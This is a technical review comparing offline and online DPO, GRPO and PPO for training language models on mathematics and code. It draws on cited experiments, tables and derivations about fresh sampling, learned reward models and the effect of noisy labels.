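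## What sampling new solutions during training adds

PPO samples new solutions from its policy throughout training, while DPO in its original form trains on a fixed set of pairs. Most comparisons of the two on reasoning tasks therefore change both the loss and the solutions used for training. Several groups have separated the effects of these changes by running DPO on newly sampled pairs.

### Why fixed pairs go stale

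Suppose a policy gets 55% of its solutions to some type of problem right. Another 40% use the wrong formula, and 5% use the right formula but contain an arithmetic error. If a developer samples preference pairs at this point, 89% of the rejected solutions will use the wrong formula. After some training, only 2% of the policy's solutions use the wrong formula. With more solutions using the right formula, the share that fail only on arithmetic rises to 20%. Arithmetic errors now make up 91% of the policy's mistakes, but only 11% of the original pairs contain one.

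Preference pairs written by people or other models can differ greatly from the policy's own outputs even before training starts. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch with CodeLlama-13B, an open coding model from Meta, on APPS, a set of programming problems with test suites. They ran DPO and PPO with two reference policies, the pretrained model and an SFT model closer to the programs in the data. Within five attempts, DPO solved 0.24% of problems with the pretrained model and 12.8% with the SFT model. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1%, so it depended much less on how closely the reference policy matched the data.

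*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the source of the pairs matters. For a problem with a fixed list of possible responses, DPO has exactly one optimum for each way of sampling the pairs. The condition for that optimum amounts to

$$\sum_j \mu_j\,(P_{ij} - Q_{ij}) = 0 \quad \text{for every response } i$$

Here $\mu_j$ is how often sampling picks response $j$, $P_{ij}$ is the true rate at which annotators prefer $i$ to $j$, and $Q_{ij}$ is the rate that the policy's implicit rewards predict. If the implicit rewards can match every preference rate, each term is zero and the sampling makes no difference. If they can't, the errors only have to cancel in an average weighted by how often each response $j$ is sampled. Fresh samples therefore improve the fit on solutions the policy writes now but worsen it on those it has stopped writing.

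### From offline to online training

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, classify training methods by $s$, the number of policy updates the developer makes before copying the new weights to the model that generates solutions. In offline training, $s$ is infinite because the weights are never copied, while in online training they are copied after every update, so $s$ is 1. Methods with values in between are semi-online. Iterative DPO, as Pang and colleagues used it, is semi-online with a large $s$, because the developer trains on a whole set of pairs before sampling the next.

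The DPO loss does not depend on which model wrote the solutions, so DPO can train offline, online or anywhere in between. In online DPO, the latest copy of the policy writes several solutions to each problem in a batch, a grader marks them, and the developer pairs a good one with a bad one and applies the DPO loss. PPO has to stay close to online training. It can make several updates on one batch of rollouts, but clipping removes more of the training signal as the policy moves away from the version that wrote them.

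Building new preference pairs from solutions sampled during training requires a way to grade those solutions, which offline DPO doesn't need. Without answer labels for a verifier, the developer has to train a reward model, pay annotators again, or use pseudo-labels. Online DPO with a reward model needs the same labels as PPO and many of the same components, but not a value model.

### The same preference pairs for both methods

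Ivison and colleagues compared offline DPO with PPO using a learned reward model. Both methods started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model based on Llama 2. They ran the comparison on each of five preference datasets, using up to 60,908 pairs from each. The reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO, and PPO sampled solutions to the problems in those pairs. In the table, the reasoning score averages GSM8K and a varied set of reasoning puzzles, and the coding score averages two sets of short programming tasks.

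| Preference data | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.8 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 50.2 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of the five | 48.5 | 49.8 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

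PPO outperformed DPO by 1.3 points on reasoning, but by only about 0.3 points when the Nectar dataset is excluded. Its lead on coding was more consistent, appearing with all five datasets, though more than half of that lead came from DPO making the model worse than it was before training. The PPO models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain some of the gain.

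The largest improvements came from using a reward model and unlabelled problems, neither of which offline DPO can use. Tülu 2 13B solved 46% of GSM8K problems before PPO. PPO raised this to 53% with a 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model and 58% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Training the policy on GSM8K's training problems, again with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, raised it to 62%. Neither the policy nor the reward model used the GSM8K answers, so this is the clearest evidence that PPO can improve reasoning with unlabelled problems. It doesn't show that PPO's loss was necessary, because a reward model can also grade new pairs of solutions for DPO.

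Unlabelled problems helped only when the reward model could score answers to them accurately. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model fitted to UltraFeedback, training on mathematics problems gave worse results than training on UltraFeedback's own prompts. Even with the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, PPO made poor use of mathematics problems from other sources. The worst result was for a later model based on Llama 3 8B. PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised its reasoning score from 58.6 to 60.8, but the score fell to 40.6 when the developers added extra mathematics and coding problems.

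### Programming problems with test suites

Xu and colleagues found a much larger difference on code. On APPS, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, the base model wrote five programs for each problem, and the tests sorted them into correct and incorrect. If all five were incorrect, the preferred program was a correct solution from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of introductory, interview and competition problems solved within five attempts.

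| Model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8 | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3 | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6 | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8 | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9 | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7 | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1 |

Iterative DPO failed to improve any of the three models. PPO didn't improve the smallest one either, but its gains grew with model size.

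The difference was starker on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. Each 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, and iterative DPO 3.2%. Offline DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code.

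PPO did well only after careful tuning. Xu and colleagues started from a basic version with a batch size of 64 and added three changes in turn, again measuring success within five attempts on APPS with the 34-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
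| With a larger batch as well | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| With a moving reference policy as well | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Basic PPO lost more than half of the model's ability at every level. Normalising the advantages (rescaling them across the batch to a standard mean and spread) recovered nearly all of it. Larger batches helped a lot on these hard problems, probably because successes are rare. If 2% of programs pass their tests, a batch of 64 contains about one success on average, and 27% of batches contain none. A batch of 512, the paper's default, contains about ten. The last change lets the reference policy's weights slowly follow the policy's, so that the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy close to its starting point.

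A developer who tries PPO once with small batches could easily conclude that DPO is better. The setup of the final comparison also somewhat favors PPO, which trained for 16 passes over the problems. DPO trained for only one, because further training made it worse.

### Refreshing the pairs every 100, 10 or 1 updates

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the refresh rate and kept nearly everything else fixed. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used about 257,000 training problems from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. A verifier graded the solutions. For each problem, they paired a randomly chosen right solution with a randomly chosen wrong one, skipping problems that lacked either kind. The table shows the percentage of correct solutions, averaged over 50 attempts per problem. Math500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, and AMC23 is a small set of American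 competition problems.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Fresh samples improved DPO by 3.5 to 5.2 points on Math500 with the loss unchanged. Differences among the last four rows are mostly within the margin of error, so refreshing the pairs every 100 updates worked about as well as refreshing them at every update.

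Fresh sampling also seems to have reduced likelihood displacement. Lanchantin and colleagues observed that the preferred solutions didn't become much less likely even without the likelihood term that had helped Pang and colleagues, and adding the term brought no benefit. Like PPO and GRPO, resampled DPO can correct drops in likelihood on later samples.

Online DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly. When the reference policy stayed fixed, solutions could become very short and accuracy fell, so the developers updated the reference policy along with the model that wrote the solutions. The semi-online and online runs, including GRPO, also lost much of the variety in their solutions, and a penalty meant to preserve it was difficult to get right.

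### Why the two losses behave alike on fresh samples

It is less surprising that online DPO and GRPO did equally well once their updates are written side by side. Suppose the policy writes $K$ solutions to a problem, of which $m$ are right and $n$ are wrong. Let $g(y)$ be the direction in which the model's weights must move to make solution $y$ more likely, and let $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ be its averages over the right and wrong solutions. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that GRPO's update, without clipping, is

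$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big) = \frac{1}{K\sqrt{mn}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(g(y_i^+) - g(y_j^-)\big)$$

The right-hand side sums over every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. DPO's update also sums $g(y^+) - g(y^-)$ over pairs, but gives each pair its own positive weight.

When the policy equals the reference policy, each of DPO's weights is $\beta/2$. If DPO uses every pair, its update for that problem points in exactly the same direction as GRPO's. But the methods weight problems differently. GRPO's factor is 0.5 when half of eight solutions are right and 0.33 when only one is, so it gives the most weight to problems of medium difficulty. DPO initially gives every problem with mixed results the same weight. As the policy moves away from the reference policy, DPO also gives less weight to pairs it already separates well. Updating the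 reference policy often, as Lanchantin and colleagues did, resets these weights and keeps the two methods similar.

GRPO can also work with one pair of solutions per problem. *It Takes Two* (2025) interprets GRPO as a contrastive method like DPO, in which a larger group mainly makes the update less noisy. The paper reports that GRPO with two solutions per problem kept 98.1% of the performance it had with 16, using an eighth as many rollouts. Lanchantin and colleagues trained DPO on every right-wrong pair instead of one random pair and saw no substantial change.

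### Why resampled DPO sometimes falls short

Lanchantin and colleagues found that resampled DPO matches online reinforcement learning, but Xu and colleagues found that it falls far behind. Xiong and colleagues found that it trails by a smaller margin on mathematics. The three experiments differ in several ways.

| | Lanchantin and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, APPS | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
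| Task | Mathematics | Programming | Mathematics |
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | CodeLlama after SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base version |
| New samples | Every 1, 10 or 100 updates | In rounds | In rounds |
| Problem with no right sample | Skipped | Paired with a solution from the dataset | – |
| Resampled DPO against online method | Level | Far behind | 3.7 points behind PPO, 7.5 behind GRPO |

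The way the preference pairs were built probably explains much of Xu and colleagues' result. Their models often failed to write any correct program, so many examples paired a solution from the dataset with the model's own failed attempt. The two programs can differ in style, length and layout as well as correctness, and DPO can reduce its loss by learning any of these differences. In the offline run on CodeContests, none of the training programs came from the policy, and the trained model wrote meaningless code. PPO doesn't have to learn from unfamiliar programs, although it earns no reward on a problem it never solves.

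A difficult task also makes the starting model matter more. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already solved 47% of Math500 problems, so many training problems gave both right and wrong solutions. Sampling more solutions helps with harder problems, but Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mining or Synthesis?* that it brought diminishing returns in iterative DPO for mathematics and raised the risk of accepting flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer. Their alternative corrects the policy's failed attempts with hindsight and checks the results before pairing them. It matched or beat iterative DPO with 16 samples per problem while using about a fifth of the compute. This is more promising than filling gaps with unrelated programs, because the corrected solutions start from the policy's own work.

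Refreshes don't have to be very frequent, since 100 updates between them did no harm in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs. But a round that covers a whole dataset can take many more than 100 updates, and the policy may drift further between rounds.

The gap between PPO and iterative DPO in Xiong and colleagues' comparison is harder to explain. They ran iterative DPO with separate code, from a project that Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) described in a blog post, so the gap may reflect differences in implementation as well as in loss. The gap also varies by test. Iterative DPO scored 3.0 points below PPO on Math500 and 8.1 below on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, but 0.2 points above it on olympiad problems.

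Even imitation works well when the solutions are newly sampled during training. Xiong and colleagues also tested RAFT, which samples solutions and trains the policy to imitate the correct ones. RAFT averaged 52.3 on the Qwen model, about level with PPO and above iterative DPO. Adding PPO's probability ratios and clipping raised its average to 56.1, almost level with GRPO. The training rule can therefore still make a difference of a few points, but a rule that ignores wrong solutions came close to the best. RAFT improved faster than GRPO at first, then fell behind as its solutions became less varied.

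### When a learned reward model does the grading

Xu and colleagues' code results and Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics results all used tests or answer labels, so even resampled DPO was graded almost perfectly. These results are weaker evidence for a developer who has to grade new solutions with a learned reward model.

Both groups used learned reward models for chat, and fresh samples still helped. On a dataset of human preferences, Xu and colleagues scored the trained models with a separate reward model. DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so resampling closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. Lanchantin and colleagues used an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model and had GPT-4 judge the results. Offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons on a standard chat test, compared with 83.1% for online DPO and 75.2% for GRPO. Refreshing every 100 updates had worked well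 with the verifier but was too unstable here.

These rewards did not carry over to reasoning. After online DPO on chat alone, the model's accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Accuracy was 57.3% after training on chat and mathematics together, with the verifier grading the mathematics.

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) tested the loss and the sampling separately with a learned reward model, on four artificial tasks where a program could compute the true reward. In the arithmetic task, a 1.3-billion-parameter model had to simplify an expression step by step and lost a point for each character that would need changing. With 50,000 labelled pairs, offline DPO scored −17.1 and PPO −13.2. DPO on fresh samples, graded by a reward model fitted to the same kind of data, scored −3.5. DPO on fresh samples also beat both other methods on the remaining three tasks, and PPO did worse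 than offline DPO on two of those.

On arithmetic, most of the benefit came from sampling new solutions during training, and using those samples with the DPO loss worked better than using them with PPO. The task is far simpler than real mathematics. Singhal and colleagues also found PPO less stable, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference.

The reward model's accuracy on the policy's new solutions, measured against the true reward, also fell as training continued. At some points it was near 50%, no better than guessing. The fall was especially clear on arithmetic and on a task that rewarded the use of certain words.

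D2PO (discriminator-guided DPO) uses part of the labelling budget on the policy's newest solutions to prevent this. It starts with a reward model fitted to 1,600 labelled pairs. The policy then generates new pairs of solutions, the reward model labels them, and the policy trains on them with the DPO loss. Periodically, the developer buys labels for a few recent pairs, usually those whose two solutions get the closest scores from the reward model, and uses them to update both models. On arithmetic, the whole run used 3,600 real labels and 32,000 from the reward model.

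D2PO relies on the generation-verification gap, because its reward model has to learn from new labels faster than the policy can. On the word-choice task, D2PO with 100 new labels matched the score of DPO trained only on 300 fresh, human-style labels. The saving was less clear on arithmetic. Training on arithmetic became very unstable when the policy graded its own solutions with its implicit reward. A separate grader trained with the DPO loss did about as well as a standard reward model, so keeping the grader separate from the policy seems to matter more than the type of grader.

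The same problem came up on real mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO and used a learned reward model. The paper raises the concern that an old reward model might not be good enough to judge a changed policy. It tests retraining the reward model on the policy's latest solutions, mixed with 10% older data.

Without such updates, a learned score can fail badly. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) replaced the verifier in GRPO with a frozen process reward model. The policy almost stopped marking its final answers in the required format, and accuracy fell to 4.3%. Adding the verifier's reward to the learned one didn't prevent the collapse. By contrast, *G3PO* (2026) compared GRPO using a verifier with a related method using a learned reward model, and neither was consistently better on mathematics. The verifier did slightly better on GSM8K and Math500,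 while the two were much closer on competition problems. A good learned reward can therefore support online training on mathematics, but a method that works with a verifier may not work with a learned reward.

### Comparisons on GSM8K from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly compare offline DPO with GRPO. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) comes closest to a test with few labels. It compares Qwen2.5 models trained with DPO on about 1,200 ready-made preference pairs with models trained with GRPO on a similar number of GSM8K problems with known answers. GRPO's rewards depended on both the answer and its format.

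| Model size (billion parameters) | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| 14 | 74.0% | 75.5% |

GRPO's lead at 7 billion parameters is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 200 test questions, but its 1.5-point lead at 14 billion is well within the margin of error. Every run used the same settings, which evidently worked poorly for some model sizes, since both methods did worse at 3 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion.

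Answer format may account for a good part of these results. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, measured 75.8% on GSM8K for the same 7-billion-parameter model before any further training, which is higher than the score of either trained version in the table. The two tests used different prompts, and Mohammadi and colleagues compressed the models to save memory, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, it seems unlikely that the DPO model lost that much of its arithmetic ability.

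Li's own comparison is better controlled. It used one codebase and one family of models, and its offline preference pairs came from the models' own solutions to GSM8K problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0%, SFT on the dataset's solutions 54.4% and DPO 49.1%, averaged over three runs. At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 32.5% and DPO 34.0%. Li did not run GRPO on the larger models. On MATH, which none of the models had trained on, five methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of each other. Li attributes part of the GSM8K gap to answer format here too.

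Li also tested 20 versions of the DPO loss, with five runs of each. None was significantly better than the original, and one was 11.5 points worse. Li treats GRPO's 8.9-point lead over DPO as partial evidence against the theory that the two losses are equivalent. But GRPO trained on fresh solutions while DPO trained on fixed pairs, so the lead could come entirely from sampling.

### How much comes from sampling and how much from the loss

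Lanchantin and colleagues provide the best estimate for mathematics, because they changed one thing at a time:

| Test | Offline DPO to online DPO | Online DPO to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Math500 | +5.0 | −0.6 |
| NuminaMath | +3.2 | −0.8 |
| AMC23 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

With answer labels and a model of this size, sampling new solutions during training adds roughly three to five points, while choosing between the DPO and GRPO losses changes the result by less than one. This applies when the policy writes both solutions in each pair and the developer refreshes them often. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that resampled DPO can fall four to eight points behind in a less favourable setup, though they don't show how much of that gap is due to the loss.

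No study has separated the effect of sampling from that of the loss on realistic reasoning tasks with a learned reward model fitted to few labels. The closest result is Ivison and colleagues' 1.3-point lead for PPO, which combines both effects and came from tens of thousands of pairs. That lead is well below the gain that Lanchantin and colleagues measured from sampling alone. The models and data were different, but less reliable grading probably explains part of the gap.

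## What wrong labels do to each method

A wrong label can train a DPO policy to write a bad solution, while in PPO it can cause the reward model to overrate thousands of bad solutions. The damage depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the policy can exploit, and on how many correct labels outweigh them.

### How reasoning labels go wrong

Even standard answer keys contain mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took 300 GSM8K questions and inspected every one that at least one of several strong models got wrong. They counted 26 badly written questions and one wrong answer, or 9% in all, although the paper's text gives 5%. *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong answers and nine ambiguous questions in a sample of 1,000, or 2% in all.

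Wrong labels are much more common in questions that need an expert, where labels also tend to be scarce. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Only 668 passed unchanged. They revised 1,143, sometimes only in the worked solution, and could not settle the other 689. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) then built a set of 182 problems from the approved questions and still found 15 wrong answers. Error rates vary widely across training sets. A language model that audited about 38,000 problems for *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) flagged only 0.4% with a wrong answer or missing solutions as the main fault. In another set, *RREDCoT* (2026) found wrong answers in nearly all the easy-looking questions that were marked "hard" and lacked a worked solution. A problem that looks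 easy but that the policy never solves is therefore worth checking by hand.

A verifier can also reject a correct answer because of how the policy wrote it. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, and four common answer matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one matcher's failures, so a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection. Different units can cause the same error, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Another matcher in Xin's test accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so an answer could be off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

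Real solutions don't contain these rewrites at the same rates, so other audits give a better idea of the usual error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which matchers accepted 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Wrong rejections can be much more common on particular data. *TinyV* (2025) reports an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Test suites for code mostly make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong programs. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, measured pass@k fell by up to 28.9%.

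Some right answers come from wrong steps. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human readers found sound reasoning in only 49.6% of 117 competition-problem solutions that reached the right answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives a simple example, in which a solution finds $x = -5$ instead of $5$ but still gets the right answer because the question asks for $|x|$.

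Language models used as judges tend to accept responses they should reject, especially when the text sounds like reasoning. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Llama-3-70B accepted on average 80.6% of responses that consisted only of a symbol or a generic opening phrase, while GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

### One wrong label in each method

Suppose an annotator compares two solutions to a problem. Solution A is correct. Solution B drops a minus sign halfway through but is laid out more neatly, and the annotator picks B.

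When B is wrongly labelled as better than A, DPO makes B more likely and A less likely. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes this as turning the labelling error into a direct gradient on the policy. The gradient gets stronger as the policy improves. If correct labels on other problems have taught the policy to prefer A by an implicit-reward margin of 2, the mislabelled pair has a weight of 0.88 in the next update, about seven times the 0.12 for a correctly labelled pair with the same margin.

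The reward model's pairwise loss weights examples the same way DPO's loss does, so a wrong label affects the reward model as strongly as it affects DPO's policy. But PPO's policy learns only from the reward model's scores, and other labels may have corrected the error in those scores.

If annotators judged ten similar pairs and got eight right, the pairwise loss is lowest when the reward difference is log(8/2) = 1.39 in favour of the right solutions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the same optimum for DPO. Both methods can therefore average out scattered mistakes in principle, but a large model can also fit each of the ten labels separately. In DPO, this makes the policy more likely to write the wrong solutions that annotators preferred in the two mislabelled pairs. In PPO, it makes the reward model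 overrate those solutions, which affects the policy only if it writes something similar.

Consistent labelling mistakes are more dangerous with a learned reward model than with DPO. Suppose annotators mislabelled 25 of 500 pairs because they missed errors in neat-looking solutions. The reward model may learn to score neat solutions higher. With four rollouts for each of 50,000 unlabelled problems, those 25 labels could distort 200,000 scores, and PPO would make neat solutions more common whether or not they were right. DPO can learn the same bias, but it doesn't keep generating new solutions to reward.

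*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active wrong answer labels, which the policy sometimes produces as answers, from inactive ones, which it never produces. With an inactive label, every rollout gets a reward of zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. With an active label, the rollouts that match the wrong answer get the reward. If two of eight rollouts match it, GRPO makes those two more likely and the other six, including any right ones, less likely. DPO pairs built from the same label would mark each of the two wrong solutions as preferred over each of the other six.

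### Why noise costs more when labels are few

Suppose each preference label has the same chance $e$ of being flipped at random. If a perfect annotator would prefer solution A with probability $p$, the recorded labels favour A with probability

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The flips shrink the signal (the distance from an even split) by a factor of $1-2e$, but they don't shrink the random variation between labels. The random variation in an average of $n$ labels falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a developer needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to recover the lost precision.

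| Share of labels flipped | Signal that remains | Labels needed, relative to clean ones | Clean labels that 500 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 times | 405 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 320 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 180 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 80 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 20 |

The multipliers apply to close comparisons, where even perfect annotators would often disagree. When a perfect annotator would always choose the right solution, clean labels barely vary, so noise does relatively more harm.

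The multiplier doesn't depend on the number of labels, but losing labels matters more when the dataset is small. With 20% of labels flipped, 50,000 labels are still worth 18,000 correct ones. A small dataset also has fewer similar examples to outweigh each mistake. At the same flip rate, if three labels cover a certain type of error, there is a 10% chance that most of them are wrong. With 25 such labels, the chance is about 0.04%.

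A grader of solutions has two error rates that may differ. Gupta and Joshi show that if a grader accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong solutions and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average reward signal shrinks by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. This equals $1-2e$ when both rates are $e$. These examples come from studies in their survey:

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $J$ |
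|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, answers with artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Two graders with the same $J$ may not be equally useful. In a code generation experiment, accuracy was 20.8 without noise. With noisy graders at $J = 0.3$, it was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct code and 14.6 when most were acceptances of incorrect code.

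### A DPO loss corrected for noise

If the flip rate is known, a developer can change the DPO loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Let $m$ be the implicit-reward margin in favour of the solution that the label prefers, and let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the ordinary DPO loss. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses

$$\tilde\ell(m) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

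Here $\ell(-m)$ is the loss for the opposite label. Suppose the margin $m$ is 1 and $e$ is 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.313 for the recorded label and 1.313 for the opposite one, so the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020. If the annotator had flipped this label, the corrected loss would be (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313) / 0.6 = 1.647. When 80% of labels are correct and 20% are flipped, the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which is exactly the ordinary loss on a correct label.

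A simpler alternative, cDPO, uses label smoothing. It replaces the loss with $(1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m)$, which treats each label as only 80% certain. At a margin of 1, the two methods change the update in opposite directions:

| Loss, with $e = 0.2$ | Value at a margin of 1 | Push towards a wider margin | As the margin grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 0.269 | The push fades to zero |
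| cDPO | 0.513 | 0.069 | The push reverses above 1.39 |
| rDPO | −0.020 | 0.602 | The push never falls below 0.33 |

rDPO pushes harder because it compensates for the flipped labels that pull the other way. This works when many similar pairs balance one another. With few labels, most pairs have no such counterpart, and rDPO keeps driving the two solutions apart however wide the margin is. It can therefore fit a wrong label more aggressively than plain DPO does. Smoothing is safer here because its loss has a minimum at a finite margin.

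The correction also assumes that flips are random and equally likely for every pair, and that the developer knows the flip rate, which must be below one half. A developer could estimate the rate by having an expert rejudge a sample of pairs. But mistakes in judging reasoning are rarely spread evenly across pairs. If annotators miss a certain subtle error 60% of the time, most labels for such pairs are wrong, and a correction based on an average rate of 20% would strengthen the wrong preference. Even when every assumption holds, rDPO removes bias but doesn't restore lost information, so the developer still needs about 2.8 times as many labels.

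### Tests of robust losses

Recent tests give only modest support for fixed corrections. *PLC-DPO* compares eight robust or alternative losses with plain DPO on three models and seven sets of chat prompts, using an ordinary preference dataset with no added noise. cDPO lost to plain DPO in 18 of the 21 comparisons. The paper's own method uses the policy's current margin to estimate whether each label is correct, flipped or close to a tie, and adjusts the loss accordingly. Across a wider set of 57 comparisons, its average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. A policy trained on few labels would have less reliable margins for these estimates.

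Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested random label flips and flips that favoured shorter responses. When 20% or more of the labels had the length bias, Dr.DPO, a loss designed to resist noise, ranked new pairs less accurately than plain DPO. Their alternative held up better. It gives less weight to pairs whose margins shrink sharply after a small change to the model's parameters. Without added noise, it scored close to DPO on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, with 40.3% against DPO's 41.8% for one model and 56.0% against 55.5% for another.

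Qu and colleagues also got better results than several versions of DPO at medium and high flip rates. But all of these noise results are for dialogue or summarisation, so they may not carry over to reasoning.

### Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics can tolerate a lot of random noise in its rewards, but how much depends heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a PPO experiment that reversed the verifier's rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

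Realistic errors in answer keys do more harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct answers with wrong ones that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced itself, so these labels were active. GRPO lost 1.5 points on average with 10% wrong labels, and 9.0 points on MATH-500 and 10.0 on AIME with 100%. They also tested five changes to GRPO that might reduce the damage, including a correction for known noise rates, but none was consistently better than plain GRPO at 50% noise.

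Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original 600 were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected version. A developer with a few hundred labels can check every one, which would probably help more than an algorithm designed to tolerate wrong labels.

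Yang and colleagues tested a similarly small set of 800 mathematics problems. They replaced some answers with strings that Qwen3-4B-Base was unlikely to write, which should waste those problems without teaching anything false. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

| Unreachable labels | GRPO | GRPO with label repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
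| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% |

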